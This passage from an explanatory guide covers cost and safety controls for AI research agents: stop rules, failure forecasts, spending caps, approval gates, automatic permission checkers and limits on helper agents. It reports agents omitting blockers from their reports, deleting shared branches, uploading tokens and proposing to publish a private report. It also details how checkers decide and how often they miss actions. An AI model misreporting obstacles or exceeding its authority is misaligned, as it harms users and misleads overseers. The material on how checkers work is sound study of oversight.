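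In the enforced version, the harness made the agent answer after five useless results in a row. Average success rose for all four open models and for Haiku 4.5, which went from 50.1% to 59.8%. Simply telling the agent its budget raised success by a similar amount for three of the open models and by more for the fourth, so the main reason to enforce the rule is to reduce cost. The enforced rule ends a hopeless search at about the same point however large the budget is.

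Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that based its decisions to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to. It still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

In this test, stopping meant answering from memory, but a research agent should usually report a gap instead. The threshold of five may also need to change, because it suited tools that recovered within three failures. Zhang and colleagues found that the rule can stop an agent just before a slower recovery. The counting takes little compute. For three of the open models, a program that looked for key words in the agent's notes did almost as well as asking the agent for a verdict after every search.

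### Asking the agent whether it can still finish

Stopping a run because success has become unlikely requires a forecast of how it will end. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAGEN* whether agents can make this forecast themselves. They let each agent work without a budget and recorded the resources each turn used. Then they replayed the run to the same model one turn at a time, and at each turn the model had to give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible. The forecasts could not affect the work because the run was already over.

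The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They worked in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a cap of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, questions that take several searches, with a cap of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, repairs to real software, with a cap of 160 turns
- Warehouse, a simulation of 24 weeks of stock management with limits on money, time and storage space

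A range scored zero if it missed the true remaining usage, *R*. If it contained *R*, it scored 1 − (width ÷ *R*), with a minimum of zero. For a run that needed another 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 900 to 1,100 would score 0.8. Forecasts of 500 to 1,500 and 600 to 900 would both score zero, the first because it is too wide and the second because it is too low.

A model's skill at a task correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with its skill at forecasting it. In Search-R1, Opus answered the most questions correctly (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time. Sonnet answered 71.1% correctly, and its ranges contained the true cost 36.5% of the time. Gemini was the best at recognising failing Sokoban runs and the worst at estimating the cost of successful ones.

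In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts were too low more often than too high, and weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. Such optimistic errors cause an agent following the marginal-gain rule to run too long. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their forecasts shifted sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

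Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run at the first "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" forecasts during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
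| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

The policy lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Token savings of up to 64% look surprisingly large for models that recognise failure so late. This is probably partly because a single answer of "impossible" ends the run, even if the model would have reversed that answer a turn later. The longest failed runs also use the most tokens and give the model the most chances to give that answer.

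Whether stopping runs early is worthwhile depends on the value of an answer. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 40 of them fail. Halving the cost of the failed runs saves $20. If the policy also ends three runs that would have succeeded, the operator saves about $6.70 for each answer lost. That is worthwhile for bulk work but not for an important question. This estimate doesn't include the cost of asking for a forecast at every turn.

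The headline figures overstate the savings for research agents. Early stopping saved almost nothing in Search-R1, the environment most like web research. Four of the five models finished its questions in fewer than four turns on average, which left little to save, and Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Gemini never correctly declared a failing run impossible. Savings were largest in Warehouse and SWE-bench, where runs are longer. A research job of several hours may be more like those, but nobody has tested this.

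Training improves some of this. Training on worked examples raised the accuracy with which Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, judged whether a Sokoban run would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the cost was harder, and even after a second stage of training by reward, the model's ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time. The skills also transferred badly, with models trained in one environment keeping 17% to 36% of the reward in another.

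An operator can use the forecast without trusting it much. Because the models tend to be optimistic, a forecast of "impossible" deserves more weight than a forecast of success. When a model forecasts "impossible", the harness could ask a person whether to continue, to avoid ending a run that was about to succeed.

### Quitting too soon and waiting too long

Time is harder to manage than searches because an agent can use it up by doing nothing. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five machine-learning papers that conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed the new method from each paper's code. An agent running GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 to invent a method that beat the existing ones. It succeeded in one of 15 attempts, three per paper.

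Scores mostly stopped improving after about nine hours. The best run on each task then got another 12 hours and $10, but most of the extra time went on retries and the results did not improve. A rule that ended a run after a few hours without a better score would have saved most of that money.

Agents also gave up on good work, and they tended to patch the first approach that ran repeatedly instead of trying another. One agent started three training jobs in parallel and cancelled them all after 52 minutes, apparently because it took their empty logs as a sign of failure. *InnovatorBench* (2025) describes a similar case in which an agent killed a training run to look for something faster, although the run needed about 10 hours and the agent knew it had roughly 21 left.

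The opposite error, waiting too long, can be just as wasteful. In another ResearchGym run, Claude Code kept waiting for a training job that had crashed. The job's log stopped growing at 12:57 pm. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening, the last time at 10:13 pm, and found the same size and timestamp each time. It noted that the timestamp was stuck but decided that the computer was probably buffering the output.

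Garikaparthi and colleagues observe that agents looked at signs of activity, such as a busy processor, but did not track progress. A harness can track progress for them and alert the agent or a person when a log has not changed for half an hour. It can also require a reason before the agent kills a job that would finish within the budget. The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may be more patient, although the Claude Opus 4.8 agents in the six-day study by Kirgis and colleagues were also impatient.

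### What to report at a stop

A run that stops early can still be useful if the reader can see how far it got. Suppose the boiler agent runs out of searches after covering eight of ten countries. Its report should give the eight dates, state that the search limit ended the run, and name the two countries it did not reach. It should also separate those two from any country where the agent searched and found no restriction. A blank entry could mean either, and a reader who mistakes "not searched" for "no restriction" may order the wrong boilers.

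Models sometimes fail to report obstacles. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". An exhausted search budget is a similar obstacle, so operators should expect some reports to omit it. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, so requiring agents to report obstacles is one of the better uses for a written rule.

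The harness can log which limit ended the run, how many searches failed and which sites refused access, and attach this record to every report, so that readers don't have to rely on the model's own account of these facts. If it also stores the reason for each stop, the operator can check whether the limits are set correctly. A cap that ends 40% of runs is probably too low for the questions people are asking. The model has to list the parts of the question it left unanswered, and a checklist written at the start of the run makes that list easier to produce and check.

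The agent also needs enough tokens left to write its answer. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), the software halts the search if the agent has not yet proposed an answer when its tool calls run out or its remaining tokens fall below a set share. It then has the model answer from the most promising unfinished line of work. The early halt is worth copying. Forcing an answer suits a benchmark that marks a blank as wrong, but readers of a research report could mistake a guess for a finding unless the report labels it as a guess.

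### Money caps as the last stop

If every other stop condition fails, a spending cap can still limit the bill. It has to be a hard cap, because an alert only works if someone sees it and stops the agent. The four providers below all offer hard caps, but their defaults and coverage differ.

| Provider | Without any action by the customer | What a customer can cap | At the hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
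| Anthropic | A monthly cap of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the tier | The account or a workspace | Requests fail until the next month or a higher limit |
| OpenAI | A monthly usage limit that depends on the tier | The organisation or a project | Requests fail until the next month or a higher limit |
| AWS | No project spend limit | Up to ten projects, in a limited release | AWS pauses the project and stops its resources |
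| Google Cloud | No spend cap | One service in one project per cap | New requests to that service fail |

In OpenAI's settings, a monthly spend limit stops usage only if the customer also turns on a switch labelled "Enforce a hard limit". Someone who missed the switch could mistake an alert for a cap, which might explain how the developer with the stray keys went over a $600 limit. In an older forum thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a user reports that OpenAI had changed organisation budgets from hard limits to notifications without telling customers.

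When an account reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, it receives the same type of error as an ordinary rate limit, but without the usual waiting time. Software that keeps retrying will fail until the next month, so a harness should recognise this error and end the run. For companies whose developers share one key, Anthropic's *claude apps gateway spend limits* describes separate caps for each developer, so that one person's runaway agents cannot use up the shared budget.

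AWS requires a limit of at least $20, or more if it expects the project to spend more. It sends warnings at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit. Customers can also choose to have AWS block new resources about seven days before a project would reach its limit, and shut down the most expensive resources about four days before. These measures suit a slow rise in costs, not a bill like the DN42 agent's, which built up in about a day.

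Google's caps take effect faster but cover fewer services. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes because they use estimated costs rather than the final bill. Google made them generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). They cover only four services (the Gemini API, Google's agent platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions), so they do not limit what an agent spends on ordinary servers. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* advises setting the cap slightly below the real limit, since customers still pay for any overshoot. If someone lifts a cap by hand, it will not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.

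A monthly cap only loosely limits a single run, because an agent that goes wrong early in the month can spend the whole allowance overnight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restore service at the start of the next month, so an agent that is still retrying will start spending again.

### Whether hard caps should be the default

Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that every service that charges by usage should have a hard spending cap by default, because agents make it very easy to start things that cost money. Customers could opt out by ticking a clearly worded box accepting the charges. A warning email is not enough, since a faulty program can spend several hundred dollars more while the customer is asleep.

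Existing defaults vary. Vercel's *Spend Management now pauses production deployments by default* announces the kind of default he wants, though it applies only once a customer has set a spending amount. The web-hosting company then takes the customer's live sites offline when spending reaches that amount. Workspaces at the French company Mistral AI have no monthly cap unless somebody sets one, according to its *Manage Workspace usage and limits*.

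The main objection to a cap is that it can cut off useful work. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023), a blog post about AWS, lists three drawbacks: the customer's service goes down, businesses struggle to choose the right amount, and somebody has to watch usage closely to avoid hitting the cap. Willison accepts that businesses dislike errors but expects most of them to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He offers no survey to support this, and a shop owner whose site would go offline on its busiest day might prefer the bill.

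The damage can also outlast the interruption. AWS permanently deletes a project's data if the project stays paused for 90 days and the customer does nothing. One of the optional early measures can delete the weights of a fine-tuned model, which the customer then has to train again. Google's caps delete nothing, but storage and other fixed resources still cost money.

The objection to hard spending caps is weaker for research agents, because interrupting a run usually only delays a report. It becomes serious when the agent shares a project with a live application, since one cap then stops both. An agent with its own project can have a hard cap that affects nothing else. The cap should be higher than the total that the run limits allow. If each run is limited to $2 and the operator plans 100 runs a month, normal use cannot exceed $200, so a hard cap of $250 should never interrupt a legitimate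 run. An alert at $200 would then mean that a run limit has failed or that someone has started more runs than planned.

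## Asking for approval before an action

A spending cap limits how much money a run can lose, but it doesn't stop the agent from publishing a private file, which costs nothing and can't be reliably undone. An action like that needs an approval gate, where the harness makes the agent wait for an answer before it acts. How well the gate works depends on the judgement of whoever answers.

### One request, from proposal to answer

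An agent at Anthropic was uploading a report to an internal drive when the upload failed. It then proposed publishing the same report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists this among the actions that an automatic checker stopped inside the company. The agent was Claude Code, running in "auto mode", in which a second model answers most approval requests instead of the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which auto mode handles a request, with a few exceptions for especially sensitive files. The first step that applies decides the outcome:

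1. The harness compares the action with the user's rules. An allow rule lets it run, a deny rule refuses it, and an ask rule sends it to the user.
2. If the action only reads something, or edits a file in the agent's working folder, it runs.
3. Anything else goes to the checker, which allows or blocks it.

Publishing a report is neither reading nor a local edit, so the request reaches the third step unless a rule covers it. The user had asked for an upload to an internal drive and hadn't mentioned a public site. The checker blocked the action, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. In Manual mode, which has no checker, the same request would have gone straight to the user.

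Rules are the most dependable part of this process because they involve no judgement. A deny rule holds in every mode, even the one that turns the other checks off. A user can also type "don't upload anything" into the conversation, which gives the checker a reason to block uploads. But the checker finds that instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so it no longer applies if compaction removes it, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a guarantee.

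A refusal can be ambiguous too. If the user clicks "no" to the public site, the agent may reasonably try another. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission decisions and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

### Which research actions need a gate

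Asking for approval is worth the interruption when an action is hard to undo, affects someone else or spends money. Few steps in a typical research run meet any of these conditions.

| Action | Gate? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching, or reading a public page | No | Each one is harmless, and there are too many to review |
| Saving notes in the agent's own folder | No | The user can delete or correct them |
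| Sending a file or private text to an outside site | Yes | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Signing in to a site | Yes | The agent then acts in the user's name and can reach private data |
| Paying, or starting a service that charges | Yes, showing the price | The money may be gone before anyone sees the bill |
| Downloading code and running it | Yes | The code can do whatever the agent's account can do |
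| Writing to another person | Yes | The recipient will take it as the user's own message |

Similarly, Claude Code's auto mode by default allows read-only web requests but blocks the agent from running freshly downloaded code or sending sensitive data to outside addresses.

An agent comparing gas boiler rules in ten countries might make ten searches and open twenty pages. Requiring approval for each would interrupt the user thirty times and give them no basis for deciding, since they cannot know what a page contains before the agent opens it. Reading can still do harm when an agent makes too many requests, as the 200,000 requests to the Education Department's website showed, but a budget limits that better than approval requests do.

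Some operators require approval before an agent first visits a new site. OpenAI runs its own Codex agents under a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. That works for software projects, which mostly contact the same few services. But a research agent constantly visits unfamiliar sites, so the same policy could bring back most of the thirty prompts.

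### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people have seen so many harmless requests that they approve new ones without reading them. The usual evidence is that people rarely refuse. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to the company's August figures. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, asked before 15.8% of tool calls over one week and that users approved 97.1% of the requests. At those rates, a run with 200 tool calls would bring about 32 prompts, and the user would refuse about one.

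A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a very careful person will approve 97% of them. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code presents a plan for the whole job and asks whether to go ahead, users reject 39% of plans, so they are willing to refuse when they have something worth reading. The two rates measure different things, though. Rejecting a plan means choosing "keep planning" and telling the agent what to change, so many of those rejections were probably about the approach to the work rather than any danger in it.

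Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. Approval without close review was least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and most common for access to the internet, outside services and connected tools (36%). This is a problem for research agents because they spend most of their time on the internet.

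Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Other differences between the groups could still explain it, so it doesn't show that warnings make people careless. The sample was also not representative, and the developers reported their behavior from memory.

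Part of the problem is that some approval prompts leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or exposed files, and traces 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For instance, a prompt might show a short command that started a script but not what the script would do, so even a user who read every word could not judge whether to approve it.

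Many users eventually turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 13.4% of the Kiro sessions started with all tools trusted. Requiring approval for every action may therefore lead users to disable approval entirely.

### What 1,053 testers approved

To measure how well people catch dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful.

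The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the checker disagreed, and the other two figures in this table follow from that.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the checker stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the checker missed, a lower share than they caught overall. A person who clicks through prompts is therefore a poor backup for the checker, at least in these conditions.

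The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If fast testers reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, part of the decline would reflect a change in who was being tested. Fatigue also cannot explain why the testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands early on.

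The 13.6% figure may depend heavily on the test setting. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have correctly assumed that the commands could do no real damage. A researcher whose own client list was about to be sent to an outside site would probably check more carefully. The study also covered only clearly dangerous commands, not those whose danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic was testing its own product just before making it the default, and it published the result in a product announcement. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these problems to explain fully, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well people protect their own work.

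Anthropic also looked at real sessions, which avoids the artificial setting. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that share their data. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have involved more live databases to begin with.

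### How the automatic checker decides

Anthropic built the checker mainly to catch what it calls overeager actions, in which the agent understands the goal and is trying to help but does something the user would not have approved. The company keeps an internal log of them. In one entry, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code store. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Another agent, told to "cancel my job", searched for jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else.

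The checker compares the action with what the user has asked for, using mainly the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the checker, and it removes the contents of pages and files so that text planted in them cannot reach the checker directly. According to Anthropic, adding both back made the checker worse at catching overeager actions. The checker missed the fewest when the harness also removed the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

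The decision has two stages. First, a fast filter allows or blocks the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter blocks the action, the same model evaluates it again using step-by-step reasoning, and this second decision is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the slower reasoning.

The checker is instructed to judge an action by what it will do, whatever the command looks like. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the checker is supposed to assess the script, which matters for cases like the scripts that spent $453 through stray keys. The checker also reviews work that an agent hands to a helper.

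After a refusal, the agent may look for a safer way to continue. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session count.

Nobody is available to approve actions during an unattended run. In March, Anthropic's software ended such a run when it reached either refusal limit. According to the September documentation, the software instead blocks the action and lets the agent keep working. An operator who wants an overnight run to end after repeated refusals should check what the current version does, and may need to add that stop to the harness.

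### Error rates, worked through for 1,000 actions

A checker can block a harmless action or allow a dangerous one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Anthropic's March figures show this trade-off.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Invented attempts to send data out missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
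| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also makes the checker miss two to three times as many overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. An operator can reduce such errors by stating exactly what the agent may do. For example, "Upload the report to the team drive and nowhere else" is much easier to apply than "share the report".

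The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic's sampling method adds more doubt, because each case came from a session in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may well be the hardest to catch.

Suppose 1,000 actions reach the checker, of which 990 are harmless and 10 are overeager. An ordinary run would produce far fewer overeager actions, but using 10 makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

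| Who answers | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions stopped | Overeager actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Checker, missing 17% | 4 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Checker, missing 9% | 4 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| Checker, missing 30% | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Person, catching 13.6% | Not measured | 1.4 | 8.6 |

Even by the pessimistic figure, the checker performs much better than the person. The comparison is rough because the testers saw clearly dangerous commands, while most overeager actions are subtler, and because a real user knows the project better than a tester does. The person would also need nearly three hours to answer 1,000 prompts at ten seconds each.

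If only one of the 1,000 actions is overeager, the checker still blocks about four harmless ones, so roughly four out of five of its refusals are false alarms. A user who notices this may start overriding refusals without reading them, which is another form of approval fatigue. Letting the agent look for an alternative helps, because a false alarm then usually leads to only one retry and the user never sees it. At the same rate, the checker would raise twenty false alarms in about 5,000 harmless actions. If a session reaches twenty refusals much earlier, it is worth checking whether the agent keeps overreaching or the checker lacks information about the user's systems. Anthropic says missing information is the usual reason.

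Later tests suggest that the March rates are somewhat out of date. The checker now normally runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions. The checker missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards, including on attacks that Anthropic never saw. But a low miss rate on deliberate attacks does not guarantee a low one when an agent exceeds its authority while trying to help. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. Anthropic's own analysis found most of the misses in such cases.

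### Approval modes in Codex

OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox to limit what the agent can access and a separate approval policy to determine what happens when the agent tries to go beyond those limits. Claude Code's modes partly combine the two. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page, describes three modes.

| Mode | Inside the workspace | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | The agent reads and edits files and runs routine commands | The user decides |
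| Approve for me | The same | A reviewing model decides |
| Full access | No boundary applies | The agent goes ahead without asking |

OpenAI recommends the first for most tasks, and users of its desktop app have to enable the other two in the settings before choosing them. Anthropic, by contrast, makes auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to the December 2026 version of its documentation.

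Developers who configure Codex in a file have finer control. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* lists the current policies as "on-request", "never" and a "granular" option that handles different kinds of request separately. An older policy, "untrusted", which asked before any command outside a known-safe set, no longer works, and settings that still name it produce an error. Under "never", Codex doesn't ask for approval, and any action the sandbox forbids fails. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) pairs this policy with a sandbox that lets the agent write only in its workspace. That combination suits an unattended research run because the agent never stops to wait for approval.

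Codex has a separate setting for web search. By default, it searches an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, without contacting live sites, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An agent can therefore search without network access or an approval prompt. Full access changes the default to live results.

In "Approve for me" mode, a reviewer model handles only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

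In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. The rate in Anthropic's March figures was 83%, but OpenAI invented its cases and Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions, so the two rates do not show which checker is better. If the reviewer does not give a usable answer, the action does not run.

Anthropic's checker examines most shell commands wherever they run, but the Codex reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, so the position of the sandbox boundary is very important. If the workspace contains a client's confidential files, a Codex agent can alter or delete them without review. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides what it intends.

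Kiro's checker can allow or block an action, but it can also pass the action to the user when it is unsure. In a week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions and the checker reviewed the rest. It sent about 2% of those to the user and blocked fewer than 1%. The user would therefore see about six prompts per 1,000 actions, compared with roughly 158 at the earlier rate. Six prompts are few enough to read, and if the checker is right about when it is unsure, they are the ones where a person's knowledge helps most.

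### Every action, the plan, or a second model

The argument for approving every action is that only the user knows exactly what they meant. Anthropic concedes this, calling the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews each action carefully. But few people seem to work this way for long, and the testers did badly even at the start. Prompts would therefore need to be better as well as fewer. In the survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to a file were less likely to approve without scrutiny four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive data. An upload prompt could similarly show the destination and the full text that the agent is about to send.

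A person who approves a plan reads one document instead of dozens of commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) names two systems, ACE and Devin, in which the user approves the plan instead of each step. For the boiler question, the agent might submit a plan that lists ten countries, relies on official sources, and proposes one paid legal database costing up to €20. The user would notice a missing country in seconds and could cross out the database.

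A research agent chooses most of its steps from what it reads along the way, so a plan written beforehand cannot cover them all. No plan would have included publishing the report on a public site, because the idea arose only when the first upload failed. In Claude Code, approving a plan does not approve every later action, and the user chooses whether to review those actions or have the checker do it. There is also some evidence that people want to be asked during a task. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, described by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked, 59% wanted it to check with them when it left the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

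Review by a second model is fast (the median in Kiro is under a second) and unaffected by fatigue. However, it has a steady miss rate that users cannot lower by taking more care, and most of the figures in its favour come from companies that sell it. One independent comparison, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, is partly reassuring. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions under one of three systems: approving each action, review by a model, or a policy that the participants wrote themselves. The self-written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. These results count against relying on human approval and against expecting users to write good rules unaided.

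The three approaches work best on different decisions, so a research agent can use all of them. The person approves the plan, because people have been shown to push back at that stage. Rules cover actions that are always or never acceptable, and the checker handles unforeseen actions in between. A few actions should still go to the person even if the checker would allow them. Anthropic's announcement making auto mode the default still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business depends on). Some customers apply this advice more widely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each tool call by hand when working on live systems, and a manager at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These customers were selected for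 a company's marketing, but their precautions are sensible.

For most research runs, the personal list would contain only payments, sign-ins, messages to other people, and files that leave the organisation. An ask rule can send each of these to the user even in auto mode. If nobody answers, the safest default is to refuse the action, continue the rest of the research, and list the refusal in the report. In the boiler report, the agent would then note that it did not consult the paid database because nobody approved the €20, and the user could decide the next morning whether to pay for access.

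## Limits on starting helper agents

A limit of ten searches per agent allows 110 searches if the agent starts ten helpers with the same limit. Each helper also adds actions to check and may be able to start helpers of its own. Operators therefore need to limit how many helpers an agent may start, how many levels of helpers there may be, and how many searches the whole group may run.

### Why research agents start helpers

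A single agent would have to research the ten countries in the boiler question one at a time. A lead agent can divide them among three helpers that search at the same time. Each helper has its own context window, so search results about Germany don't take up room that another helper needs for Italy. The lead agent receives short summaries instead of the source pages.

Separate contexts can save tokens because agents don't reread each other's results. In the earlier token example, one agent running twenty searches processed 1,092,000 input tokens. Two agents running ten searches each would process 594,000 between them, plus the tokens for the lead agent's own work. In practice, delegation usually increases token use because the group does far more searching. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems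 about 15 times as many, which is nearly a fourfold increase from one agent to several.

The extra resources improved the answers on Anthropic's internal research test, where Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 helpers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The group split up the task and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Running helpers and their tool calls in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

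These models are long out of date, and the test doesn't separate the effect of delegation from the effect of a bigger budget. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp scores, token use alone explained 80% of the variation. A single agent that used as many tokens might have closed part of the gap, although Liu and colleagues found that agents working alone often leave most of a large budget unused.

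### Anthropic's effort rules

In early versions of Anthropic's system, agents started 50 helpers for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted one another with updates. Anthropic concluded that agents struggle to judge how much effort a question needs, so it added an effort scale to the lead agent's instructions. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures and excludes the lead agent's calls.

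| Question | Agents | Tool calls for each | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple fact | 1 agent, no helpers | 3–10 | 3–10 |
| A direct comparison | 2–4 helpers | 10–15 | 20–60 |
| Complex research | More than 10 helpers, with clearly divided responsibilities | No figure | No maximum |

Anthropic says the written rules help prevent overspending on simple questions, but it doesn't report how often the lead agent follows them. The row for complex research sets a minimum number of helpers but no maximum, so an agent that mistakes a simple question for complex research could start 50 helpers without breaking the rules.

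The lead agent also has to divide the work clearly. When it asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one helper looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each helper an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

Newer systems can use code to divide work among helper agents. Claude Code can write a program that starts the helpers and keeps their intermediate results out of the lead agent's context. Anthropic calls this program a dynamic workflow. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in research workflow searches from several angles, cross-checks the sources and votes on each claim. It runs only when the user invokes it.

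Helper agents became generally available in Codex in March 2026, as Willison noted in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*. Codex starts them when instructed to by the user or by an instruction file that applies to the project. ChatGPT Work requires an explicit request at most settings, but its highest setting, Ultra, lets the model delegate without one.

### What unlimited delegation adds up to

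If every agent starts *k* helpers and this continues for *d* levels, the total number of agents is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*d* = (*k*^(*d* + 1) − 1) / (*k* − 1).

If one agent starts ten helpers, and this repeats for three levels, there are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents. At 15 calls each, the top of Anthropic's range for a comparison, they make 16,665 calls. If every call were a one-cent search, the searches alone would cost about $167. No single agent would look unusual, because each makes only 15 calls and starts at most ten helpers.

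The table shows how different limits change the total, counting only searches and page reads as calls.

| Limit | Agents | Calls |
|---|---|---|
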